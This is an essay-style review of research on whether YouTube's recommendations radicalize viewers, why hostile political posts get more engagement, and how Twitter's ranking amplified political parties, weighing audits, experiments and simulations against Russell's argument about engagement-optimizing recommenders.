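The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018), in the New York Times essay *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, wrote that she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 presidential campaign to check some quotations, and YouTube then started to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she tried other subjects, the recommendations again seemed to go further than what she had just watched. For example, videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions.

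Tufekci claimed that recommendations become more extreme as a viewer follows them, which people now call the rabbit hole, and that viewers change in response. Researchers have since tested the two claims separately. CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) quotes her comparing YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they want even more of it. That is a preference shift, as in Russell's account, although the restaurant could cause it without planning ahead.

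### Commenters who moved toward the far right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for large-scale evidence that viewers had moved toward extreme channels. It compared three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "Alt-lite" denies being white supremacist but entertains white supremacist ideas. The "Alt-right" supports fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate.

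The researchers couldn't see what anyone had watched, so they collected 72 million comments by almost 6 million users on 349 channels, which belonged either to these groups or to media outlets such as Vox and the Guardian. They identified users who had at first commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos, and checked whether those users later commented on Alt-right ones.

Of the people who fit this description in 2017 and whom the researchers could still trace, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, later commented on an Alt-right video. In the more recent cohorts, 3% to 4% commented on at least three such videos, compared with under 1% of people who had started on the media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the two milder groups. The share who had started on the media channels never exceeded 6%.

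So a good part of the Alt-right's audience came from milder channels, although most people who commented on the milder channels never moved to Alt-right ones. Comments can't show why people moved. The hosts of these channels often appeared together. For example, Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Someone could get from Rogan to Spencer by following the guests, without clicking on any recommendations.

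To study the recommender separately, Ribeiro and colleagues collected about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019. They then simulated a user who follows five random recommendations in a row. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, this user came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time with channel recommendations and about 0.05% of the time with video recommendations. Even the 0.05% figure is probably too high, because the simulation left out recommendations to channels outside the study, which made up more than three quarters of the total.

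They hadn't logged in to YouTube, so it knew very little about whom it was recommending videos to. They declined to make bold claims about the algorithm for this reason, and because YouTube might have promoted Alt-right videos more widely in the past, when many of the commenters were moving.

### The 2019 change

In December 2019, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev published a study of recommendations among about 800 political channels. They found that the algorithm tended to favor mainstream media over radical or fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026). Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, object that Ledwich and Zaitsev used accounts with no watch history, so their study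 can't capture what YouTube recommends to actual users. The objection also applies to the study by Ribeiro and colleagues. Ledwich and Zaitsev later repeated their audit with personalized accounts and found moderate filter bubbles, meaning that accounts tended to get recommendations matching what they had already watched.

By then YouTube had changed its recommendations. In 2019 the company announced measures against "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, according to Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. YouTube claimed that these measures halved the watch time that borderline content and harmful misinformation got from recommendations. It also claimed a 70% fall in watch time from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Chen,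 Nyhan and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these claims against data on what people watched.

If the first claim is roughly right, recommendations had previously led to about twice as much viewing of such content, which gives the early critics some support. Later studies are also limited in what they can show about Russell's argument, because they examine a recommender whose owner had deliberately limited recommendations of these videos. Such a system could be harmless even if one tuned only for engagement would be harmful.

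### How viewers reach extreme channels

The best evidence on viewing before the change comes from browsing records. Homa Hosseinmardi and others (2021) analyzed what some 310,000 Americans viewed on YouTube and other websites between 2016 and 2019. People often reached radical videos through links on other websites, and those who watched them tended to view similar material off YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues later wrote in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) that in such panel studies, viewing of radical videos didn't increase on average, either over time or with session length. A strong rabbit hole effect should have produced an increase. But the records don't include the recommendations people saw, so YouTube could have kept offering extreme videos that most viewers ignored.

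Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded YouTube's recommendations as well. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension save the YouTube pages they visited, for a median of 133 days. The researchers combined experts' earlier lists into one of 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and another of 290 "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke. The alternative category is broad enough to include Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

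A small minority of participants did most of the viewing of both kinds of channel. They had high levels of racial and gender resentment, and many subscribed to the channels they watched. Only 3% of participants who subscribed to none of these channels watched one of their videos because YouTube had recommended it.

Most participants' resentment scores came from a 2018 survey, so the videos they watched in 2020 can't have caused the resentment. Earlier videos could have, and Chen, Nyhan and colleagues raise the possibility that YouTube had radicalized susceptible people before 2019. Subscriptions are also ambiguous evidence of demand, because someone who subscribes to a channel to see more of it may have first found it through a recommendation.

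Reviews of this literature can make the case against the recommender look stronger than it is. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) counts six of seven studies as implicating the recommender in pathways to extremist content. In one of the six, researchers using a browser plug-in found that 9.2% of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel. This appears to be an early report from the project by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, who concluded that in 2020 the algorithm was not sending people down rabbit holes. In another, researchers found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, which shows that a route exists but not that anyone takes it.

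### What YouTube offers to partisans

Megan Brown and others (2022) tested YouTube's recommendations on real accounts without letting the owners choose what to watch. Participants logged in, started from an assigned video and clicked the recommendation in a fixed position more than 20 times in a row. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, describe the result as a modest correlation between users' own ideology and the slant of the recommended videos. The recommendations also leaned center-right whatever the user's politics.

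Haroon and colleagues ran a much larger test, a sock-puppet audit in which they trained 100,000 automated accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political categories. They scored each video from −1 (left) to 1 (right) by whether the people who had shared it on Twitter followed well-known figures on the left or the right. They had deposited the data by July 2022.

| | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
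|---|---|---|
| First homepage recommendation in the same category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First eight homepage recommendations in the same category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| Share of same-category videos after following 20 recommendations | Roughly stable | Up 37% |
| Average slant of same-category videos, start to finish | −0.75 to −0.79 | 0.77 to 0.79 |

The homepage mostly showed partisans the kind of videos they had been watching, with some from the other side. The increase in extremity was statistically significant but, as Haroon and colleagues say, small. The average had little room to rise because it covers only videos that already scored beyond 0.6 in either direction. The 37% increase is clearer evidence that the very-right accounts moved further into partisan content.

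They also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. The share rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined, and 36% of the accounts came across at least one such recommendation. These figures are compatible because an account with a 2% chance at each of 20 independent steps has a 33% chance of seeing at least one. But the list included categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so not every channel on it was extreme. People can also ignore recommendations that a sock puppet would follow automatically.

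Researchers disagree about which side the recommender favors. Haroon and colleagues found that it leaned right, even for accounts they trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right videos. But *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion using accounts that imitated six types of user, from far left to far right. Differences in labels, training videos and dates could all contribute to the conflict.

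### Separating the viewer from the recommender

A sock-puppet audit can't show what a partisan user would have watched without YouTube's recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues approximated this with what they call counterfactual bots, in four steps:

1. They took a real user's viewing history and selected 120 consecutive videos.
2. Four automated accounts watched the first 60 of these in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each account.
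3. One account went on to watch the user's next 60 videos. The other three took only recommendations: one always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers compared the average partisanship of the last 60 videos. If the account that copied the user watched more partisan videos than the others, they attributed the difference to the user's preferences.

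Suppose the account copying a far-right user has an average score of 0.20, where 0 is neutral, and the account that always plays the top recommendation averages 0.08. (I invented these numbers.) By choosing for himself, the user would have watched videos that were considerably more partisan on average than the ones YouTube recommended. A researcher running an ordinary audit would record only the 0.08 and might report that YouTube feeds this user partisan videos.

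The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Only 1.12% of the sampled histories were mostly far-right, so the researchers deliberately selected many of these. Of the 125 users the accounts copied, 32 watched almost only centrist news and 93 were in the far-right group, including all 17 of its heaviest viewers.

For the centrist users, all four accounts watched similar, largely nonpartisan videos. For the far-right users, the accounts that took recommendations watched less partisan videos than the one that copied the user, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. After adjusting for what users had watched before, the researchers estimated a gap of 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, so following the homepage led to the least partisan viewing. The gap stayed about the same over the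 60 videos, whereas it would have changed if recommendations had steadily become more extreme.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the account had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage took longer to change, especially for accounts with the longer history.

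Manoel Ribeiro, who led the study of commenters and also worked on this one, wrote in a summary on X that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

This is good evidence against the idea that recommendations pull viewers steadily toward the extremes. But the method counts whatever the user watched next as the user's own preference. If YouTube had given him a taste for far-right videos over the previous three years, that taste would count as his, and the recommender would look like a moderating influence. The same would happen if YouTube offered him one extreme video among 29 mild ones and he chose the extreme one. The experiment measures where the recommender would lead someone from now on, but doesn't show how he came to want what he now watches.

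### Do partisan recommendations change opinions?

Liu and colleagues tested Tufekci's second claim, that recommendations change viewers, in four randomized experiments with a total of 8,883 people. They built a website that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos on gun control or the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, which began in June 2021 and April 2022, participants watched an opening video and then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the rest, the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. Everyone answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and again immediately afterward. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

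The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals who got balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Opinions moved much less. Only two differences in policy views were statistically significant, both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. With slanted recommendations, conservatives moved 0.03 points further to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 points to the right.

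The experiments could reliably detect average effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the largest effect consistent with the data was 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step to the right on every five-point question. Among moderates shown slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This effect of the opening video makes it less likely that the method was too insensitive to detect persuasion.

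Slanted recommendations didn't reliably hold people's attention either. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video stayed 4.9 minutes less with slanted recommendations. Liu and colleagues suggest that these "moderates" were still somewhat liberal, so they may have left because the site kept recommending conservative videos. If so, recommending partisan videos would increase watch time only when they suit the viewer, and would reduce it in the short run when they favor a side the viewer dislikes.

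In the fourth experiment, in May 2024, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became steadily more extreme, while others stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the constant ones. Liu and colleagues had to construct the increasingly extreme sequences themselves, because in the real recommendations they collected, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. But those recommendations weren't personalized.

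The average session in these experiments lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues defend this length by noting that other persuasion experiments in the same journal had a median exposure of 101 seconds and often found effects. Their results make a large, immediate effect on the average viewer unlikely, at least for these two issues. But Russell's and Tufekci's arguments are about slow change. A shift of 0.001 per session would be far too small for these experiments to detect. If it accumulated over 200 sessions, it would move someone a fifth of the way across the scale, but it might also wear off by the next morning.

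There is a little evidence from longer exposure. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Haroon and others that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time. The researchers found that nudges could increase the amount of balanced news people watched and make their viewing less one-sided, but they detected no effect on attitudes. This suggests that people's viewing can change without changing their opinions, although the nudges encouraged more balanced viewing, not more extreme viewing.

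### Short videos

Most of this research is about the older form of YouTube, with a homepage and a list of recommendations beside each video. YouTube Shorts, which launched in 2021, plays short videos one after another. Viewers can skip a video but don't choose the next from a list, so the recommender controls more of what they see. The fixed sequences in Liu and colleagues' fourth experiment resemble this format but didn't adapt to the viewer.

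Two audits found that recommendations on YouTube Shorts drift away from the subject an account starts with. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) compares chains of recommendations that began with the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and general content, and reports systematic drift. It cites earlier research in which Shorts favored viral or emotionally engaging videos over serious subjects such as politics and education. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) used software to caption still images from the videos, then compared the captions and images along each chain. They also found consistent shifts, and notable differences between politically sensitive and general topics.

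A chain of recommendations can change topic without becoming more extreme. One that goes from the South China Sea to cooking may well have taken the viewer out of politics altogether. The results for long videos therefore may not carry over to Shorts, in either direction.

### Could a small average hide large effects on a few people?

Researchers largely agree that YouTube recommends typical viewers more of what they already watch, especially on the homepage, and that each recommendation is at most slightly more extreme than the last. Extreme channels have a small audience, and most of those viewers show other signs of wanting to watch them. These findings don't rule out severe effects on a few viewers.

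Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out a small group of highly susceptible people. If slanted recommendations moved only one viewer in 50 from the middle of the study's opinion scale to one end, the average would move by 0.01, half the smallest effect that any of the first three experiments could reliably detect. They found no larger effects when they compared viewers by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, but susceptible people may have little in common on these measures.

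Heavy viewers of far-right videos are also too rare to study in an ordinary sample. They made up 1.12% of the histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled. At that rate, an experiment on 2,500 people would include about 28 of them, divided between the two kinds of recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately selected such viewers and found that the recommender moderated their viewing the most. The recommender is therefore unlikely to have been driving the heaviest viewers further to the right in 2021 and 2022.

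That study included only 32 centrist users, too few to reveal a move toward extreme videos that happens to one viewer in a thousand. The 3% figure from Chen, Nyhan and colleagues is more informative here. Among 100 million viewers who don't subscribe to alternative or extremist channels, 3% would be 3 million people who watched at least one such video after a recommendation. Most of them presumably didn't keep watching such videos, but if one in a hundred became a regular viewer, that would still be 30,000 people. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound, and they didn't measure whether people's opinions changed afterward.

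The recommender may also affect which videos exist. The audits and experiments described here all took the available videos as given, and varied or recorded only which ones people saw. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* treats extremism as a product of both what creators make and what viewers watch, with the platform's incentives affecting both. Haroon and colleagues note that creators can earn money from problematic videos. If a few thousand devoted viewers make an extreme channel profitable, its owner will keep posting, and people will be able to find the videos through searches or links from other sites.

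## Why do posts that attack the other side get more engagement?

Posts that attack political opponents probably get more engagement because people are more likely to share them, argue in the comments or press the angry button. A recommender that maximizes engagement will then favor such posts even if it never changes anyone's tastes. This is the main rival to Russell's explanation of divisive feeds, and a commenter on Zach Groff's post had already proposed a version of it. It requires only a myopic ranker, which most large platforms had, and users who already respond strongly to hostility.

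Most of the studies compare posts and don't follow people over time. So they can show that the simpler explanation is enough to produce a divisive feed, but they can't rule out Russell's.

### Moral and emotional words

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for things like the user's number of followers. They called the effect moral contagion.

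Positive language sometimes spread posts too. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Most people tweeting about the subject at the time were celebrating. In tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with 31% more retweets, and positive ones made no clear difference. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased retweets more among people who shared the author's politics than among opponents.

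Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data, then tried the same method on six other sets of tweets, on subjects such as Covid-19, #MeToo and Brexit. They found the effect in only two sets. When they added the original study's controls to their analysis of those two, the effect remained only in tweets about the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

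They then counted how many times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In four of the six sets, each additional letter was associated with more retweets, by as much as 13%. In five sets, the letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words did by itself. The letters are not a plausible reason to share a tweet, but longer tweets contain more of every letter and may spread further for other reasons, which could explain part of the result. In samples this large, a correlation can easily be statistically significant without being evidence of cause.

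Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied in 2025 with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the original study with a sample of 849,266, using a method registered in advance, and again found that moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing. Across all the available studies, they estimated the increase at about 13% (95% confidence interval 6% to 20%), according to *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications.

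The reply is good evidence that the correlation exists on average. But replication alone doesn't establish that the words cause the sharing, because a misleading correlation can also recur across datasets, as the letters X, Y and Z showed. The correlation also varies with the setting. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, concludes that the effect holds only under certain conditions.

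### Words that name the other side

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found a much larger effect for words that refer to political opponents. They analyzed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. In each post, they counted references to the opposing side and to the author's own side (the in-group), including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "far-right".

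In simplified form, their model is

log(shares) = a + b × out-group words + c × in-group words + other terms

The other terms cover emotional language, the size of the account's following, and whether the post had a link, photo or video. One more out-group word multiplies the predicted number of shares by e^b. They fitted the model separately to liberal and conservative news outlets and politicians on each platform, which made eight datasets, and averaged the results:

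| One more word of this kind | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| Out-group | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| In-group | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The increase for out-group words was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress.

The 67% is the predicted increase in the number of shares a post gets for each additional out-group word. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get about 167 with one more out-group word and 279 with two. Rathje and colleagues describe the 67% as an increase in the odds of a share, but odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and their model predicts how many shares a post gets.

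A post can mention the other side without attacking it. For example, one of the most shared posts in the data simply announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. The evidence for hostility comes from Facebook reactions. Each word referring to the other side was associated with 2.19 times as many angry reactions, while each word referring to the poster's own side was associated with 57% more "love" reactions. Trump's name doesn't explain the increase in shares, because general labels for the other side were associated with an even larger increase, of 91% per word.

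More recent data suggest that this pattern can change quickly. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) examined posts by partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, both in July 2024. Hostility toward the other side was ordinarily the strongest predictor of engagement for both parties, but right after each party's leader came under threat, expressions of solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive.

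Share counts also depend on the ranking, because people can share only what they see. Suppose 1% of viewers share each of two posts, but the platform shows one to 10,000 people and the other to 16,700. The posts get 100 and 167 shares, although viewers were equally likely to share them. The platform may have shown the second post to more people because it predicted more engagement, so people's responses probably still affect the counts at some stage. But Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

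### Hiding toxic posts

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing what people see. In one experiment on real users, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts and measured how much people used the platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev also co-wrote that paper.

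Toxicity and hostility toward the other party overlap only partly. An insult between football fans is toxic but not partisan, while a politician can politely blame the other party for a recession. Stray and colleagues note that studies on simulated platforms have been inconclusive. Less divisive feeds don't always reduce use. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested lowered active time on Facebook and Reddit but raised it on X.

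### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2018 Facebook announced that it would change its ranking to promote "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to what it considered deeper forms of engagement, such as comments and reactions. Rathje and colleagues point out that posts about political opponents were particularly likely to get comments and angry reactions. They suggest that the change, which was meant to bring people closer together, may have helped spread hostility between them.

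How much angry reactions helped a post would depend on the weight given to each kind of reaction. In an invented example, two posts are seen by the same number of people. A post about a local festival gets 50 likes and 10 angry reactions, and a post attacking the other party gets 30 likes and 22 angry reactions. If both kinds of reaction count equally, the festival post scores higher, by 60 points to 52. If an angry reaction counts five times as much as a like, the attack scores higher, by 140 to 100. The attack takes the lead once an angry reaction is worth more than about 1.7 likes. Staff could therefore make a feed much angrier by changing that weight, even if users reacted exactly as before.

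In 2018, a Facebook research team warned the company that its algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Rathje and colleagues cite. Executives allegedly shut the research down, and Facebook declined to make the changes the team had proposed.

They also cite a New York Times report on internal Facebook research in which posts that users rated "bad for the world" got more engagement. Facebook tested a feature that moved such posts down the feed. Engagement fell, and the company did not approve the feature. If the report is right, this is an example of selection by testing, because staff rejected a less harmful version of the feed when it did worse on engagement. The test could have come out this way even if the feed had never changed what any user wanted.

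Those ratings also show that people can engage with posts they don't think Facebook should promote. Posts about opponents got the most engagement, but Rathje and colleagues cite survey evidence that Americans don't want political leaders to express hostility toward the other party. According to Stray and colleagues, an audit by Smitha Milli and others found that the political tweets Twitter's algorithm recommended left users feeling angry or sad.

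Someone might join an argument she wishes she had never seen. Or the people who engage with a post may not be the ones who object to seeing it. If 3% of viewers leave furious comments and the other 97% would rather have seen something else, the platform records many comments but little of everyone else's annoyance. Rathje and colleagues couldn't determine who produced the engagement in their data, so they couldn't say how much came from a small, very active minority.

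### Do likes teach people to express outrage?

Engagement could also change the people who write posts. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether likes and shares encourage people to express more outrage. They trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognize moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. The rest, who were less politically engaged on average, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

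When users got twice as many likes and shares as usual on their outraged tweets, they posted 2% to 3% more outraged tweets the next day they tweeted. The analysis adjusted for how much people tweeted and for feedback on their other tweets. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

The effect was also smaller for users whose networks were more politically extreme, although these users expressed more outrage to begin with. Brady and colleagues suggest that people in such networks learn what is normal by watching others, and so rely less on likes. But people who express a lot of outrage may also choose to follow more extreme accounts.

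To test cause and effect, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and had an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes for half of the participants, who learned to choose neutral tweets instead.

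So people can learn from likes to be calm as well as angry. Which they learn on a real platform depends on the audience and on how the ranking distributes attention. Because the experiments included an incentive, they show that people can learn what earns likes when they have a reason to try, but not how much likes matter to them in ordinary life.

This is closer to Russell's claim than the evidence on sharing is, because people change their behavior in a way that gives the platform more engaging material. But they change what they post, whereas Russell's argument is about what they click on. A myopic ranker could contribute to this change by showing outraged posts to more people, who then like them. Its training would not reward it for any outrage the poster expressed the next day, so it would not learn to give up engagement now to encourage that outrage.

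People can post more outrage without feeling more of it. In 2023, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote particular tweets, and asked other people to judge how outraged the writers were. The readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. The researchers argue that this leads people to overestimate how hostile political groups are to each other. A feed full of outraged posts could therefore make the other side look more extreme than it is, even if nobody's opinions had changed.

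### Similar patterns without engagement ranking

If divisive posts spread because of how people respond, some of the same patterns should appear on a platform that doesn't rank by engagement. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this with 500 simulated users, each controlled by a language model. The users' ages, politics, incomes and interests came from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

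Three patterns emerged in the basic version:

- Users mostly followed their own side. The study measures this as (follows between groups − follows within groups) / all follows, and the average was −0.84. That means about 92% of follows were within the same political group.
- A few users and posts got most of the attention. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts.
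- More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09. Partisanship therefore accounted for only about 1% of the variation in either.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but the basic version of their simulation did include a simple one. Half of each user's feed came from accounts the user followed, and the other half came from strangers, with a preference for posts that had many reposts.

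The version that replaced the popular posts with the newest ones is a fairer test of their conclusion. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. But users were just as likely to follow their own side, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in a feed that isn't full of popular posts.

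They tried five other changes, none of which solved all three problems. Showing users more posts from the other party made little difference, because they still engaged mostly with their own side. Promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence, and lowered the share of follows within the same group from about 92% to 87%. However, it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

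In this simulation, political sorting didn't depend on engagement ranking. Users reposted what appealed to them, which showed their followers new accounts, and the followers chose whom to follow along the same partisan lines. The study measured who gained followers and reposts, not whether anyone's opinions changed. Its findings on attention also don't show whether a few accounts write most of the divisive posts, because an account can attract a large audience without posting much.

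The results depend on whether language models behave like people. A model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may produce a stereotype, which would exaggerate the sorting. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that these models can have built-in biases, though they found the same general patterns with two other models. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports some encouraging evidence from a simulation of 13,835 X users. When the researchers added verified news to the simulated feeds, engagement with news rose, broadly as it had in a comparable study of real people. But a model that predicts how people respond to extra news may still fail to predict how they respond to an insult from the other party.

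## What political content has Twitter's ranking amplified?

In 2020, Twitter's ranking boosted the exposure of most mainstream right-wing parties more than that of their left-wing rivals, but it generally gave far-left and far-right parties less of a boost than moderate ones. In early 2023, it amplified angry posts and attacks on political opponents, although users rated the political posts it selected lower than those in a chronological feed. Both findings come from comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one. Unlike share counts, this comparison helps separate the ranking's effect from users' choices of whom to follow.

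### How to calculate amplification

Suppose 1,000 people have a chronological feed and 4,000 have a ranked one. On a given day, 100 people in the chronological group and 600 in the ranked group see at least one tweet from a certain party. The party reaches 10% of one group and 15% of the other, so its amplification is

0.15 / 0.10 − 1 = 50%

A figure of 0% means the ranking doesn't change how many people see the party's tweets, 100% means it doubles that number, and a negative figure means fewer people see them than would in a chronological feed.

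*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this measure, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. The measure counts how many people see a party's tweets, so it misses changes in how many of those tweets each person sees. If the same 10% of people see ten tweets a day from a far-right party instead of one, the party's amplification is 0%.

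A chronological feed is also a biased baseline because it favors accounts that post often. Someone who opens the app at noon mostly sees what people posted that morning. A politician who tweets once a week has little reach in that feed, so a ranking that brings back older tweets could amplify her strongly whatever her politics.

The figure also depends on whom people already follow. An account that reaches 60% of people in chronological feeds can gain at most 67%, because it would then reach everyone, while an obscure account could gain thousands of percent. And people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Those accounts then appear in their chronological feeds too, which makes the ranking's influence look smaller.

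Researchers using a different baseline can get different figures from the same feed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, a 2023 study, compares the tweets on a participant's screen with everything that the accounts they follow published. Suppose those accounts published 1,000 tweets and the screen displayed 100 of them, or 10%. If one group of accounts wrote 50 of the published tweets and 10 of the displayed ones, its amplification is

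10 / (50 × 0.10) − 1 = 100%

With this baseline, some accounts can gain only if others lose, whereas the parties that Huszár and colleagues studied all gained relative to their baseline.

### Left, right and the extremes in 2020

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. By 2020, nearly 2 million accounts in this group were active daily. Huszár and colleagues, a team of Twitter staff and academics, compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second.

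"Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter" covers 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany from April to mid-August 2020. In every country except Germany, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than the largest mainstream left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Leaving out senior ministers and opposition leaders in those two countries made little difference, and parties in government had no consistent advantage.

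Individual politicians' amplification ranged from below zero to 400%, but it had no statistically significant link to their party. This is compatible with the party results because politicians' audiences overlap, and a party's reach counts each person once. Suppose Party A and Party B each have two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 people in the chronological group and 150 in a ranked group of the same size, an amplification of 50%. If Party A's politicians always reach different people, the party's reach rises from 200 to 300, which is also 50%. If Party B's politicians reach the same 100 people in the chronological group but two separate sets of 150 in the ranked group, the party's reach rises from 100 to 300, or 200%. Right-wing parties therefore had an advantage in how many different people they reached, but a typical right-wing politician may have had none.

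The comparison between extreme and moderate parties matters more for Russell's argument. Huszár and colleagues compared six parties at the extremes, including Vox in Spain, the AfD and Die Linke in Germany, and the National Rally in France, with the largest mainstream party on the same side. The ranking generally amplified the extreme parties less. If extreme politics reliably brought in more clicks, a ranker that scored tweets on predicted engagement should have amplified these parties more. This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking wasn't promoting extreme parties to the general public in 2020.

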